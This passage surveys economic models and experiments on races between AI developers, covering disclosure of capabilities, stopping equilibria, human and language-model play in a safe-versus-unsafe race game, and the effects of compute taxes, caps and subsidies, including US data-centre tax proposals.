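Transparency has a less predictable effect when a developer cannot resume after stopping. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that stopping is permanent, and also considers a developer that learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is long on average, a developer that stopped would give up its growth long before its rival noticed and followed. Racing forever can therefore be an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain to happen eventually.

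If developers learn of progress fast enough, they always stop at some point, but each would like the other to stop first. This waiting pushes the technology further than it would go if both saw all progress immediately. Under some additional conditions, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in learning of progress.

The paper then assumes that each developer is unsure whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. "Trust" is the probability a developer assigns to its rival being rational. The paper analyzes the case where two rational developers would both like to stop immediately.

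With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational developers may still race forever, but the probability that they do is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds cuts the probability to about a quarter.

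In the intermediate range, faster detection can at first make things worse. When detection is slow, a developer that waits to see whether its rival stops runs a substantial extra risk, so it may prefer to stop without waiting. Somewhat faster detection reduces this risk, so each developer can profit by letting the other stop first, and immediate stopping is no longer an equilibrium. When detection is faster still, a developer that stops can count on a rational rival to follow promptly, and immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

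Partly improving monitoring could therefore undo restraint that complete monitoring would support. This happens because a developer that stops first takes a risk and cannot reverse its decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a developer can resume at any time, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, which they called surprising. In their model, each developer chooses its safety level only once, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions.

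*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) extends that model to contests in which luck also matters. Two states compete for a powerful technology, such as an advanced AI system, and each trades safety against performance. The paper compares three cases: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each knows only its own, and each knows both.

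When the better performer always wins, their formulas reproduce the Armstrong model. The table applies them to two competitors, with enmity and maximum capability (μ) defined as in that model.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Chance of disaster if neither knows any capability | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
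| 0.4 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

Competitors that know nothing take full precautions in every row except the second, because cutting corners would gain them too little.

Revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the two lower rows and safer in the top one, so the Armstrong result does not always hold, even without luck. Whether it holds depends on how often competitors are close in capability. When capabilities vary widely and are public, the race is dangerous if the two competitors are nearly level. If each knows only its own capability, a strong competitor assumes that it is probably ahead and takes full precautions. The race is then dangerous only if both are weak, which happens less often than two being nearly level.

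Secrecy does more harm when capabilities vary little and enmity is low. A competitor that is well ahead would take full precautions if it knew its lead. Because it does not know, it skimps on safety in case a rival is close.

The case for making capabilities public is stronger when luck has more influence on who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logit contest, in which cutting safety by 0.1 multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by exp(0.1m), where m is the contest's decisiveness. A lower m leaves more to luck. With enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6, the value at which the cut multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Below that value, rivals with nearly equal capabilities gain too little from cutting safety to take much risk, while revealing large gaps still makes the contest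 safer.

A race in which developers do not know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. A developer that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. The case with no knowledge is mainly a benchmark, since real developers know a good deal about their own systems.

The chance of disaster also rises if it depends on the loser's safety as well as the winner's, for instance because both test their systems. Each developer then loses performance by taking precautions, while part of the benefit goes to its rival. With enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 1, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities, giving both developers' safety equal weight lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

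Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of information with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles and learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have calmed that race. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and a missile build-up is not direct evidence of neglected safety.

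### Capability and conduct

The models disagree about transparency because they reveal different things to developers that have different ways to respond.

| Model | What developers learn about a rival | How they can respond | Effect of better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its capability | One choice of safety | More danger if capabilities vary widely, less if they vary little and enmity is low |
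| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its capability, in a race with some luck | One choice of safety | Less danger at low decisiveness, can be more at high decisiveness |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Its progress, after a lag | Change speed at any time | Pacing is easier to sustain |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether it has stopped, after a delay | Stop once and for all | Usually a shorter race, but early stopping can become harder at intermediate trust |

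When developers choose only once, they can use information to judge how much they would gain by cutting corners, but it cannot deter them because nobody gets to react. When they choose repeatedly, each can react to what it learns about the other's conduct, and expecting that reaction deters them from cutting corners. The same two developers could therefore be safer with secret capabilities if they choose once, but safer with full disclosure if they choose repeatedly.

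Real disclosures mix the two kinds of information. An evaluator's report on a developer's internal models shows rivals both whether the developer has kept to a slower pace and how close they are to overtaking it. An evaluator could partly separate the two by reporting only whether the developer has stayed below a set limit, not its exact position. Rivals would still respond to a deviation, but close rivals would have less reason to sprint.

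A developer that rushes ahead while years of development remain gives its rivals time to respond. Close to a decisive finish, they may have no time left, and the choice starts to resemble the one-off race. Fudenberg and Koh's two models have no such finish, and the Armstrong model and its extension don't let developers respond to each other, so none of them shows how much of the earlier restraint would survive near the finish.

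## Experiments with people and language models

In the models so far, developers work out their best responses and act on them. Two studies from 2026 tested how people and language models behave in a simple AI race. Both used versions of a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019).

### The game and the imitation method

In each round of the original game, two developers choose between safe development, which costs 1, and unsafe development, which costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. They also split market revenue of 4 each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which is split equally if they tie. A developer that always chose unsafe development loses everything with probability p, and one that chose it half the time loses everything with probability p/2. In the basic version, its rival loses nothing.

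Han and colleagues do not calculate best responses. They simulate 100 virtual developers, each with one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last choice. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × how much more the other earns))

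where β sets how much success matters. With β = 0.1, a developer copies a strategy that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The method predicts how much of the time each strategy dominates the population, and it works even if no developer understands the game.

### When safety rules help and when they cost too much

If the race takes only 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the revenue. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so finishing sooner raises the payoff. Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Their payoff is about 1.5 × (1 − p) times that of two safe developers, so they earn more if p is below 33%.

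Unsafe play spreads at much higher risks than that. As a rule of thumb, a strategy takes over if it earns more than its alternative in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. There, a safe developer ties with safe rivals and loses to unsafe ones, so it wins a quarter of the prize on average. An unsafe developer wins three quarters of it, 1.5 times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Unsafe play therefore spreads if

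1.5 × (1 − p) × 3/4 > 1/4

which holds for p below 78%.

| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Payoff if all are unsafe, relative to all safe | Strategy that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety on developers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | Unsafe | Falls by 17% |
| 60% | 0.6 | Unsafe | Rises by 67% |
| 90% | 0.15 | Safe | Little or none |

A safety rule helps only between 33% and 78%, a range that Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. With five developers the zone extends to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that beats all the safe ones.

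They measure social welfare as the developers' own average payoff, which corresponds to the joint optimum, not the social optimum. If unsafe development also hurt outsiders, a rule would become beneficial at a risk below 33%.

When the race is so long that revenue matters more than the prize, Han and colleagues argue that policy should instead encourage risk-taking if the risk, p, is between 25% and 50%. Without inspections, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2 × (1 − p), so both do better with unsafe play when p is below 50%. But conditionally safe play already displaces unsafe play when p is above 25%.

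This result depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff formula. The formula assigns no risk of a setback to a conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival, even though that developer cuts corners in every round but the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the 25% threshold would rise to 50% and the case for encouraging risk-taking against conditionally safe play would disappear.

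The simulations also assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. A regular grid made almost no difference, but unsafe play became much less common on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. That may apply to the many companies that build AI products, but the few frontier developers all compete with one another, which is closer to the original assumption.

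### How people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, players earned 1 each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

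The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players got 50 each. Only winning or tied players could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules.

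In the earlier benchmark, where players are always safe or always unsafe, both kinds of play are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. That range includes the 60% and 90% treatments.

| Maximum risk | Each player's payoff if both are safe | If both are unsafe | Safe player against unsafe | Unsafe player against safe | Equilibria | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
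| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 | Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 | Safe and unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 | Safe and unsafe | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose the safe option would earn almost nine times as much as two who always chose the unsafe one. Participants still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%. They found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Unsafe play was more common at 10% than at either higher risk, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, they added the 10% treatment later, after the first results had surprised them, and recruited a different mix of people for it. In the analysed sample, 69% of participants at 10% risk were from South Africa, compared with 23%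 at 60%. Once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant.

The benchmark also changes if players can respond to each other. A player whose rival always plays safe can win the race by half a step by choosing unsafe once and then staying safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk of a setback, this carries only a 10% risk. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once the game allows strategies that copy the rival.

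At 90%, conditionally safe play is the only remaining equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare. A conditionally safe player who meets an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never wins and so never risks a setback. This player earns 16.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for also playing always unsafe.

With strong imitation, their evolutionary model predicts much more extreme behaviour than people showed: unsafe play of about 99% at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The model fits the participants' choices best when imitation is so weak that a player copies a strategy earning 50 units more only 62% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance. The good fit therefore mostly reflects noise and is weak evidence that people chose by copying more successful strategies.

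### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest result was that people responded to their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In a second model that allows for this, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

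The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 30%. This effect was statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, however, those ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose unsafe again.

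The effect of a player's position in the race is hard to separate from that of the player's character because unsafe choices put players ahead. Cautious people therefore tend to fall behind, which can hide any effect that falling behind has on how safely they play. Giving randomly selected players a head start would be a better test. Before the race, participants also chose between gambles of different riskiness, but those choices did not predict how safely they played.

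### How language models played

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on seven language models in the same two-player game. Each model played against a copy of itself. The comparison uses 60 sequences of choices per model, 420 in total, and 340 from people. Despite the word "frontier" in the paper's subtitle, most of the models are small, inexpensive versions.

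Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%. The five other models responded to the maximum risk in different ways:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
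| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also almost always chose safe at 60%. These choices match the benchmark's only equilibrium at 10% and the better of its two equilibria at both 60% and 90%. The better equilibrium may have been easier to reach because both players were the same model and so tended to make the same choice.

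GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven patterns, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano produced 95% of its sequences in three patterns, and Claude Opus 5 produced all of its in two.

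It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but its accuracy was only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. A model with these weaknesses can give a valid answer in every round without weighing the risk against the prize.

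The wording of the prompts also had a large effect. Among models tested with different descriptions of the company executive's willingness to take risks, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-seeking description than with the most cautious one. The results therefore describe particular models with particular prompts and are poor evidence about how people or companies would act.

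### More than two players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Without special instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position. When the instructions favoured risk-taking, GPT-5-nano was more often unsafe when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues think this is because its unsafe choices had put it in the lead.

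These races do not isolate the effect of an extra competitor. They had no matching two-player condition, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. Adding players also changed the payoffs, because the players share a fixed revenue of 4 per round. Three safe players each earn 0.33 after paying for safety, while five each lose 0.20. The results neither confirm nor contradict the prediction by Han and colleagues that more competitors widen the range of risks at which safety rules help.

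### What would change if the loss were shared

Both experiments test the contest for first place more than the hazard externality, because a player's setback never hurts the rival. Han and colleagues also studied a theoretical version in which a disaster destroys a safe rival's payoff too. In a short race, this change leaves both ends of the dilemma zone where they were, which they present as a sign that their results are robust. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so a disaster has almost nothing left to destroy. The result might not hold if the loser kept a valuable business, as in Gan's model. In a long race, where a safe developer has revenue to lose, sharing the loss makes unsafe play more common because being safe no longer protects that revenue.

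The same problem arises with the payoffs from the human experiment. Suppose a single setback wiped out both players' earnings, with the same probability p whether one or both were always unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player would then earn 5.4 × (1 − p) and an unsafe one 68 × (1 − p). Unsafe play would be the better response for any p below 1, so the upper threshold of 0.921 would disappear. Mutual safe play would still be an equilibrium when p is above 0.515.

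At 90%, losing on purpose would no longer help either. A player who stayed half a step behind an always-unsafe rival would earn about 1.7 instead of 16.6, while playing unsafe too would still earn 6.8. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can reduce the shared danger by slowing down after pulling ahead, which players who commit to one strategy for the whole race cannot do.

In the weakest-link experiments of 1989, one person's choice could lower everyone's payoff, but the participants were not racing for a prize. A direct test would add such a race and compare a setback that affects only the winner with one that affects both players.

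A more realistic experiment would also need different stakes. Participants could lose only what they had won in the race and kept their £2 fee, so they could not end up worse off than when they started. A developer could lose far more in a catastrophe than it hoped to win. Neither study included a condition without a rival, so neither can show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. The participants were also anonymous, could not talk to each other and had two minutes per choice, whereas companies have boards, public reputations and years to decide.

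People tended to respond to unsafe play with unsafe play. This finding is the most relevant to real developers because restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on developers responding this way when a rival speeds up. The participants saw their rival's choice after every round, but a developer may not learn for months that a competitor has cut its safety work.

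## Compute prices, taxes and caps

The players in those experiments had to take the payoffs as given. A government can change them by charging for speed or capping it. A corrective or Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.

### A tax on pace

In the five-developer example, a tax of t per unit of pace changes the condition for a developer's best pace from 12 − x = 0.2X to

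12 − t − x = 0.2X

With five equal developers, this gives each a pace of x = (12 − t)/2, so a tax of t = 8 lowers each developer's pace from 6 to the joint optimum of 2.

The tax rate of 8 equals the harm that one more unit of pace does to the other four developers at the optimum, where the total pace is 10 (4 × 0.2 × 10 = 8). At the untaxed equilibrium this harm is 24, but a tax of 24 would stop all development. If the regulator also counts harm to outsiders, the right rate is about 9.8, which slows each developer to a pace of 1.09.

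The developers gain from this tax even if the government keeps the revenue. Each pays 16 and ends with −4, compared with −36 without the tax. If the government returned the revenue in equal shares, each would end with 12. The rate would then have to be 10 to have the same effect, because each developer would get back a fifth of its own payments.

A cap changes a developer's best response only if that response would exceed the limit, in which case the developer stops at the limit. Under a cap of 2 each, all five developers would prefer to go faster, so they all stop at 2.

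### When the tax misses one developer

Suppose the tax of 8 reaches only four developers, perhaps because the fifth is in another country. A taxed developer's pace is then 4 − 0.2X, and the untaxed developer's is 12 − 0.2X. The five paces add up to 28 − X, so the total is 14, instead of 10 when all five are taxed. Each taxed developer runs at 1.2, and the untaxed one runs at 9.2.

Taxing four of the five developers is still a large improvement over no tax. If the tax revenue is refunded, the five developers' combined payoff rises from −180 to about 25, compared with 60 under full coverage. Even before any refund, each taxed developer gets −15.5, up from −36 with no tax. But the untaxed developer gets 48.5, so each of the five would prefer to be the untaxed one.

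A higher tax on the four doesn't solve the problem. A rate of 10 lowers the total to 10, but only because all four stop and the fifth accounts for the whole total. Capping each of the four at 2 works less well than taxing them at 8 and leaves a total of 16.7. Capped developers stay at 2 when the fifth speeds up, whereas taxed developers slow down because the higher total makes their own last unit of pace more harmful to them.

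The example favors partial coverage because the harm depends on the developers' total pace. If the harm depended only on the fastest developer's pace, the same choices would increase it, since the fastest pace rises from 6 to 9.2.

### When the regulator gets the numbers wrong

A tax of 8 and a cap of 2 have the same effect only if the regulator knows the harm and the revenue. The table shows what happens when the regulator sets the tax and the cap for the original example, but the harm or the revenue turns out to be different. Payoffs are per developer and assume the tax revenue is returned.

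| True situation | Best common pace | Pace under the tax | Payoff under the tax | Payoff under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the regulator assumed | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Harm half as large | 3.4 | 2.7 | 19.6 | 17 |
| Harm twice as large | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Revenue of 18 per unit, not 12 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 24 |

The tax works better when the regulator misjudges the harm. Developers bear part of the harm themselves, so if they know its true size, they adjust their pace and undo some of the regulator's error. That advantage disappears if they share the regulator's mistake, because they stay at 2 under either policy. Developers probably know more than a regulator about their own systems, but it is much less clear that they know more about the chance of a catastrophe.

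If developers gain more from speed than the regulator thought, a tax will be too weak, but a cap will still hold. A prize for coming first increases that gain. In the earlier example, the prize of 100 makes each unit of pace worth another 4, so the tax would have to be 12, and a tax of 8 would leave everyone at a pace of 4. The contest supplies most of the incentive to race in Gan's baseline, and nobody has measured the contest's real strength. This seems a fairly good reason to prefer a cap, as long as the regulator can apply it to every developer.

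### What dearer compute does to safety

A regulator cannot directly observe how fast developers are advancing AI, so most proposals target compute. But a limit on compute also affects safety work and service to customers.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price of compute changes and developers divide what they buy between performance and safety. A developer that puts Xp units into performance and Xs into safety gets

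p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. The constants A and B measure how productive each kind of work is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much compute doubles the result. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. At θ = 0, it is no harder.

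A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses d if there is one. Each developer also pays a price r per unit of compute.

Putting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to

Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The odds fall if θ is greater than α/β, so cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous and more expensive compute makes it safer. If θ is less than α/β, the opposite holds, because developers buy less safety when compute is more expensive. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies in equilibrium when the developers are identical.

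The next table applies their equations to two identical developers, either of which can cause a disaster. It uses α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1, and the price of compute doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. With these values, the dividing line is θ = 1. Levels can't be compared across rows because they depend on the units of performance.

| θ | Change in safety compute | Change in performance compute | Chance of disaster before | After the price doubles | If the price doubles for performance compute only |
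|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −46% | −54% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| 1 | −50% | −50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.5 | −53% | −44% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% |

Doubling the price of all compute helps little here, and in the top row it does harm. In the bottom row, developers cut safety compute by more than performance compute, but the danger still falls because their weaker systems need less work to make safe.

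Raising the price of only performance compute lowers the danger in every row. This policy would require checking what developers run on their chips. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe capability research as safety research, and some projects are both.

Jensen and colleagues think safety and performance probably conflict substantially. But they give self-driving cars as an example of a product that customers will buy only if it is both capable and safe, which would mean a low or even negative θ. They also cite experiments in which helpful language models and harmless ones improved similarly as they got larger. Those experiments concern chatbot behaviour, so they are weak evidence about how the work needed to prevent a catastrophe grows as systems become more capable.

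The model also leaves out customers. Higher compute prices raise the cost of serving them as well as the cost of research, so a developer could respond by selling less while continuing its research. The equations don't show which use of compute would shrink first.

### Cheap compute for one developer

Prices can also differ between developers, for example when a cloud company gives its partner a discount. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the probability of a disaster as close to zero as one wishes, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. The favoured developer's rival becomes practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the favoured developer still faces competition and uses part of the discount to compete harder. As the subsidy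 grows, the danger may therefore rise before it falls.

This result assumes that the developers care about performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted a more capable system for its own sake would keep trying to improve performance even without a rival. The subsidy also creates a near-monopoly, and the model leaves out the harm that would do to everyone else.

The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and halve the price of compute for one or both.

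- If θ is moderately high, helping the stronger developer is best. A wider lead takes pressure off it, and it spends more on safety.
- If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is usually better. Both are willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.
- If θ is very high, giving no subsidy is best.

Helping the more careful developer is often not the safe choice. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve is better than subsidising a rival that considers it trivially easy. When their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can make things worse. If the careful developer is careful because it expects to lose more in a disaster, subsidising its less worried rival is often better, because the worried developer will not give up much safety to keep up, and the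 rival will compromise less on safety once it is ahead.

Jensen and colleagues did not prove these results. They calculated equilibria for many combinations of parameters, almost always with two developers, and accepted a claim if it held for every combination they tested. They advise against relying on intuitions about extreme subsidies when considering moderate ones.

### More resources for every firm

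In Jensen's model, the effect of cheaper compute depends on the technology. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of firms matters too. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance that it is catastrophic depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number, above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

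Additional resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they have room to spend more on safety as well as speed, but make it more dangerous when there are many. A tax or cap on compute would therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but could increase it in a concentrated one. In the Harris School of Public Policy announcement, Dziuda said "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggested limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain. According to the announcement, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could lead private firms to be more careful.

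Neither paper establishes which side of its threshold the industry is on. The critical number depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much safety a given budget buys, and the value of θ is just as uncertain. In both papers, a general restriction on compute does not automatically improve safety.

### Moving compute from one developer to another

A government might also shift compute between developers without changing the total. The neutrality result for public goods suggests that this may achieve nothing. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that small redistributions of wealth among people who all contribute to a public good don't change the total amount provided.

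Suppose two people have 60 and 40, and each wants total contributions to a public good to equal half the sum of their own wealth and the other's contribution. In equilibrium, the richer person gives 26.7 and the poorer gives 6.7, for a total of 33.3. If the government moves 5 from the richer person to the poorer, they give 21.7 and 11.7. The total is still 33.3, and each still has 33.3 to spend privately.

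Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. Each contributor's wealth plus what the others give must equal some amount that depends only on the total, G. Adding this up over n contributors gives

total wealth + (n − 1) × G = a function of G alone

The equation does not include how the wealth is divided, so the division can't affect G. The argument fails if the transfer involves somebody who gives nothing or makes a contributor stop giving. In the example, if the government instead moves 10 from the poorer person to the richer, the poorer one stops giving, the richer one gives 35, and the total rises.

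Unlike this kind of wealth, compute that a developer keeps for itself also helps it take the prize from others. That alone does not rule out neutrality. If safety research protected everyone equally no matter who did it, and every developer did some, a developer that received more compute could put all the extra compute into safety. The developer that lost compute could cut its safety work by the same amount, leaving every developer's capability and the race unchanged.

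But who gets the compute can matter even if the total stays the same, because much safety work protects only the system on which a developer does it. In Jensen's model, moving compute from one developer to another makes one system safer and the other less safe, and the two changes may not cancel out. The move also changes the gap between the developers, so both reconsider how much to spend on performance. The distribution also matters if the recipient spends nothing on shared safety research, because it will put the extra compute into capability.

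### Taxes that governments have proposed or passed

Governments have begun to tax AI, though mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, and gives lost tax revenue, job losses and the burden of data centres on communities as reasons for them. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which means a higher tax on profits would not affect their pace today.

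The clearest example of an enacted measure is a tax in Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. From July 2026 to June 2028, data-centre operators there pay $0.011 per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) reports that the state will collect at most $600 million a year. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which about 90% of the state's data centres have used, according to the National Law Review. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* reports that Maine has repealed such an exemption and that Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs.

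Virginia's tax is much smaller than the corrective tax in the example, which takes two-thirds of the revenue from each unit of pace. For an AI chip that uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and rents for $3 an hour, Virginia's tax adds less than two cents an hour, or about half a percent. The state reaches its limit on collections at roughly 55 terawatt-hours a year. Further consumption raises no more revenue, so the incentive to use less may weaken.

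Several federal proposals would go further:

- Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross revenue of data centres, at a higher rate for those that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The draft leaves the rates open. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%.
- Senator Mark Warner would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment immediately unless they meet an environmental standard. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) cites an estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.
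- Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay by giving the government half of their shares, as The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* describes.

These were still proposals in late November 2026, but their prospects had improved. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Akin expects Wyden to chair the Senate committee responsible for taxes in 2027. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while other laws often need a larger one. That makes a tax easier to pass than many other kinds of AI regulation.

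A tax on data-centre revenue would probably raise the price developers pay for compute, with the uncertain effects that Jensen and colleagues describe. A flat percentage tax on developers' own sales may have even less effect on the race. In Gan's model, it would reduce the prize and the value a developer keeps without the prize by the same proportion, so every developer would choose the same speed as before. The tax would slow developers down if they also feared losses that it did not reduce, such as the shared harm in the five-developer example.

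### Relocation and measurement

The most common objection is that a tax will drive AI work abroad. Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would do this and also slow productivity growth. The Tax Foundation raises a similar concern about the Warner and Wyden proposals. Relocation is worse for safety than a rival that the tax never covered, because the tax no longer slows the developer that moves. In the five-developer example, a developer that moved abroad alone would raise its payoff from −4 to 48.5. If all five moved, the total pace would return to 30.

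That risk is smaller if the tax is collected where people use AI rather than where the data centre stands, because a developer could not avoid it by moving its chips. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favours a tax of this kind on each token (a word or piece of a word that a model processes). But the tax would not cover compute that the developer uses for training or for its own research. It might even encourage a developer to switch chips from serving customers to research, which would speed up the race.

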